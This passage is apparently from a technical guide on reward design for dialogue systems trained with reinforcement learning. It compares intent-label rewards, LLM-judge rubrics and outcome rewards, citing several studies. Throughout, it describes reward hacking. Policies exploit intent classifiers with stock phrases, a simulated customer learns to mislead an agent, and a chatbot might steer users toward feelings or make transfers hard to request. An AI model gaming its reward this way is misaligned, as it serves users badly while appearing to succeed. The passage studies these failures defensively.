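Matching a label taken from a human reply is an established idea in dialogue training. *EmpRL* (2024), for example, rewarded replies for matching the human reference's level of empathy. Newer systems tend to make label matching one of several reward terms, which limits how much the policy can gain from label matching alone.

Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained an insurance sales system, *PersuaRL*, on a weighted sum of five terms. The weights were 0.35 for an LLM judge's score, 0.20 for relevance to the conversation, and 0.15 each for persuasion strategy, consistency with the user's intent and avoiding repetition. As in the safety task, the intent is the user's, such as asking for a quote or expressing a concern.

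The intent term can favour replies that don't answer the user's question. A classifier estimates the user's intent, and the reply scores well if it resembles the average of utterances labelled with that intent. Those utterances are users' messages, so a reply can score well by sounding like a customer's request. For example, restating the question ("You'd like to know what the plan covers") could score well. The relevance term also gives double weight to similarity with the user's latest message, and the repetition term doesn't penalise repeating the user because it compares the reply only with the system's previous one.

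The system's structure protects against this. The reward trains only a selector, which chooses which of four specialised models to consult, and there are just 16 possible combinations. A separate model writes the reply and learns only by imitating reference replies. The selector therefore can't invent a stock phrase, but this design also limits how much the reward can improve the replies.

Kirti and colleagues tested the intent term by removing it. Word overlap with the reference reply, measured by METEOR, fell from 0.250 to 0.220, and the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.991 to 0.969. The other measures also concerned similarity to the reference, so this ablation can't establish whether the term made replies more persuasive or helpful. People rated the complete system well above an imitation-trained model, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one term.

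The researchers also trained three writing models directly on the same reward. METEOR scores rose slightly for one model, from 0.156 to 0.161, and fell for the other two. The researchers describe the results as consistently better than those of the untrained models, but these scores don't support that claim. The reward seems to have worked better for choosing helpers than for training the writing models.

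In *MIThinker* (2026), by Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, the label is even less directly tied to the reply. Their model writes a counsellor's private "thought", which assesses the client's state of mind and picks a strategy, such as an open question or a reflection. Another language model then writes the reply. The reward is the sum of three scores of up to 1 each, for the thought's format, its agreement with a reference thought, and its reasonableness as rated by a preference model. The strategy label is one of six items in the agreement score, so matching it adds at most a sixth of a point to a reward that can reach 3.

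Because the label has so little weight, the model gains little by hacking it, but the label also has little influence on training. Compared with imitation alone, training on all three rewards lowered the share of the agent's questions that were open from 87.8% to 74.8%, closer to the 52.1% in good human sessions. An LLM judge's empathy rating rose only from 3.04 to 3.10 out of 5. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three rewards. The model can also name the right strategy in its thought and still write an unhelpful reply, because the label reward doesn't score the reply.

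A developer might instead subtract points for known bad wording. Narayanan and colleagues similarly penalized their simulated customer for naming its intent directly, to make it harder to understand. But when they classified about 50 of its opening messages per match, the number that named the intent directly rose from 25 in the first match to 37 in the third. The customer had learned to surround its request with shop names, amounts and other details that misled the agent.

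The larger reward for causing mistakes may have outweighed the penalty, or the wording may not have triggered it. Without an ablation, it is hard to tell which. A penalty on stock phrases could fail for either reason. A policy that loses points for "You should do something about that" may switch to "It might be worth taking some action here."

### Replacing the label with a rubric

If intent was only a stand-in for quality, the developer can stop scoring intent and have an LLM judge apply a rubric (a list of written criteria). For the duplicate charge, the rubric might require that a reply address the charge, offer a workable step or ask for a fact needed to choose one, and make no false promises. Replies A and C would pass, and B and D would fail. The rubric corrects both the under-specified label and the assumption that only one intent is right.

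Rubrics take more compute to apply. If the judge scores three criteria separately for 16 replies, each conversation needs 48 judgements by a large model. A policy can also learn to exploit the judge, as in Gandhi and colleagues' DailyDialog experiment. Specific criteria leave the judge less to interpret than a general request to rate quality, but a reply can still appear to meet them without doing so.

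A fixed rubric may also suit one stage of a conversation better than another. Someone in distress may need reassurance at first and practical advice later. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to write a new rubric at each turn. Each rubric divides its weight between understanding the user's situation, acknowledging their feelings and helping them move forward, with specific criteria under each heading. An LLM judge scores all candidate replies for a turn against the same rubric.

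The rubric writer learned first from 1,500 examples and then from 2,800 pairs of replies that people had compared. It earned a higher reward when its rubric favoured the reply people preferred. Labels for support strategies, which are similar to intents, helped set the rubric's priorities. For example, if the preferred reply mostly acknowledged feelings, the rubric was supposed to give the most weight to acknowledging feelings. No reply earned a reward simply for matching a label.

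Huang and colleagues replaced the rewards in two existing training methods with these rubrics and reported large gains in tests of empathy. The gains varied with the judge. On the EMPA benchmark, their best model scored 83.54 with Gemini-2.5-Pro as judge, compared with 28.11 for the strongest earlier method. With GPT-5.5 as judge, the scores were 38.44 and 25.42. All three judges in the main comparison scored the new method higher, so one judge's quirks can't explain the result. However, language models may share a bias toward replies that people would find less helpful.

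Changing the rubric during a conversation also creates a possible exploit. The policy's reply affects what the user says next, which affects the next rubric. If acknowledging feelings is an easy way to score well, the policy could in principle learn to keep the user talking about their feelings. The developer can check for this by comparing how the rubric's weights change during a conversation before and after training. People should also judge whole conversations, since each reply might look reasonable by itself.

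### Rewarding the outcome

An outcome reward depends on what the conversation achieves. For the customer with the duplicate charge, the reward might depend on whether the bank opens a dispute or the shop returns the money. "You should do something about that" gets no reward unless the problem is solved, and a clarifying question can get as much reward as advice.

Narayanan and colleagues' banking agent had to choose among six tools to serve 78 kinds of customer request. It earned 1 point for choosing the correct tool, lost 1 for a wrong one and lost 1.5 for inventing one. A fixed LLM judge could add or subtract up to 2 points for the whole conversation. The agent also lost points if it skipped the identity check. It never had to name the customer's intent, so it had no intent label to game.

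On 12 held-out scenarios, the agent's rate of choosing the correct tool rose from 75% to 100%, and the share of conversations that passed a strict test rose from 25% to 50%. The failure rate stayed at 33%. Before this training, the agent failed by choosing the wrong tool; afterwards, it failed by missing procedural steps or handling the conversation badly. Twelve scenarios are too few for precise estimates, but the change in the kind of failure is plausible because the training directly rewarded correct tool use.

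The simulator needs to know which tool is correct for each request, although the researchers describe their method as free of human labels. Real customers' requests don't come with that information. For a deployed system, Narayanan and colleagues suggest using signs that a case was resolved, such as how often customers call back or ask for a person. A policy can game these too. Customers may stop calling because they have given up, and a chatbot could reduce transfers by making them hard to request.

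Outcome rewards may also arrive only after ten turns, and then a helpful question and a pointless remark receive the same credit. Simulated users provide outcomes faster, but a policy can learn tricks that work only on them, as Su and colleagues' chatbot did. Casual conversation may have no clear outcome to reward.

### When to keep the intent classifier

A narrow classifier takes little compute and is easier to audit than these replacements. A developer can check its errors for each label on a thousand hand-labelled examples. An LLM judge is harder to audit, partly because a new version of the judging model may give different scores under the same rubric.

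A hard gate on intent makes sense when the intent is itself a requirement, such as when a survey bot must ask questions and never give advice, or when a shop forbids its chatbot to promise refunds. In these cases, a helpful reply with the wrong intent is unacceptable. The classifier then measures compliance with the rule, and something else must measure quality. An intent gate can also save money if the classifier runs before an expensive judge. At a pass rate of 40%, the judge would score 60% fewer replies. The saving is not worth it when several intents would be acceptable, because the classifier would reject clarifying questions before the judge could score them.

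The classifier can also remain useful as a monitor after it is removed from the reward. For example, it can detect a sudden rise in commissives, which may mean that a chatbot has started making promises. Because the score no longer affects the reward, training does not push the policy to exploit it.

Any new reward needs the same tests as the old one, starting with the list of bad replies and the comparison between the best of 16 replies and a random one.

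| Diagnosed cause | Change to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier passes garbled text | Retrain it on labelled exploits, then add a second classifier | New exploits, and more rejections of good replies |
| The classifier misreads replies that depend on the previous turn | Give it the conversation | Replies that repeat the user's words |
| Useful replies fail because their intent differs from the target | Accept several intents, or make intent a small bonus | Stock phrases for the easiest accepted intent |
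| Replies have the right intent but are empty, irrelevant or false | Multiply by a usefulness check, or use a rubric | Replies that exploit the new judge |
| Most groups of replies earn nothing | Give partial credit for failed checks | Useless replies that live on partial credit |
| Replies look good but problems remain unsolved | Reward the outcome | Tricks that work only on simulated users |
| A rule requires a particular intent | Keep the classifier as a gate and measure quality separately | Replies that comply without helping |
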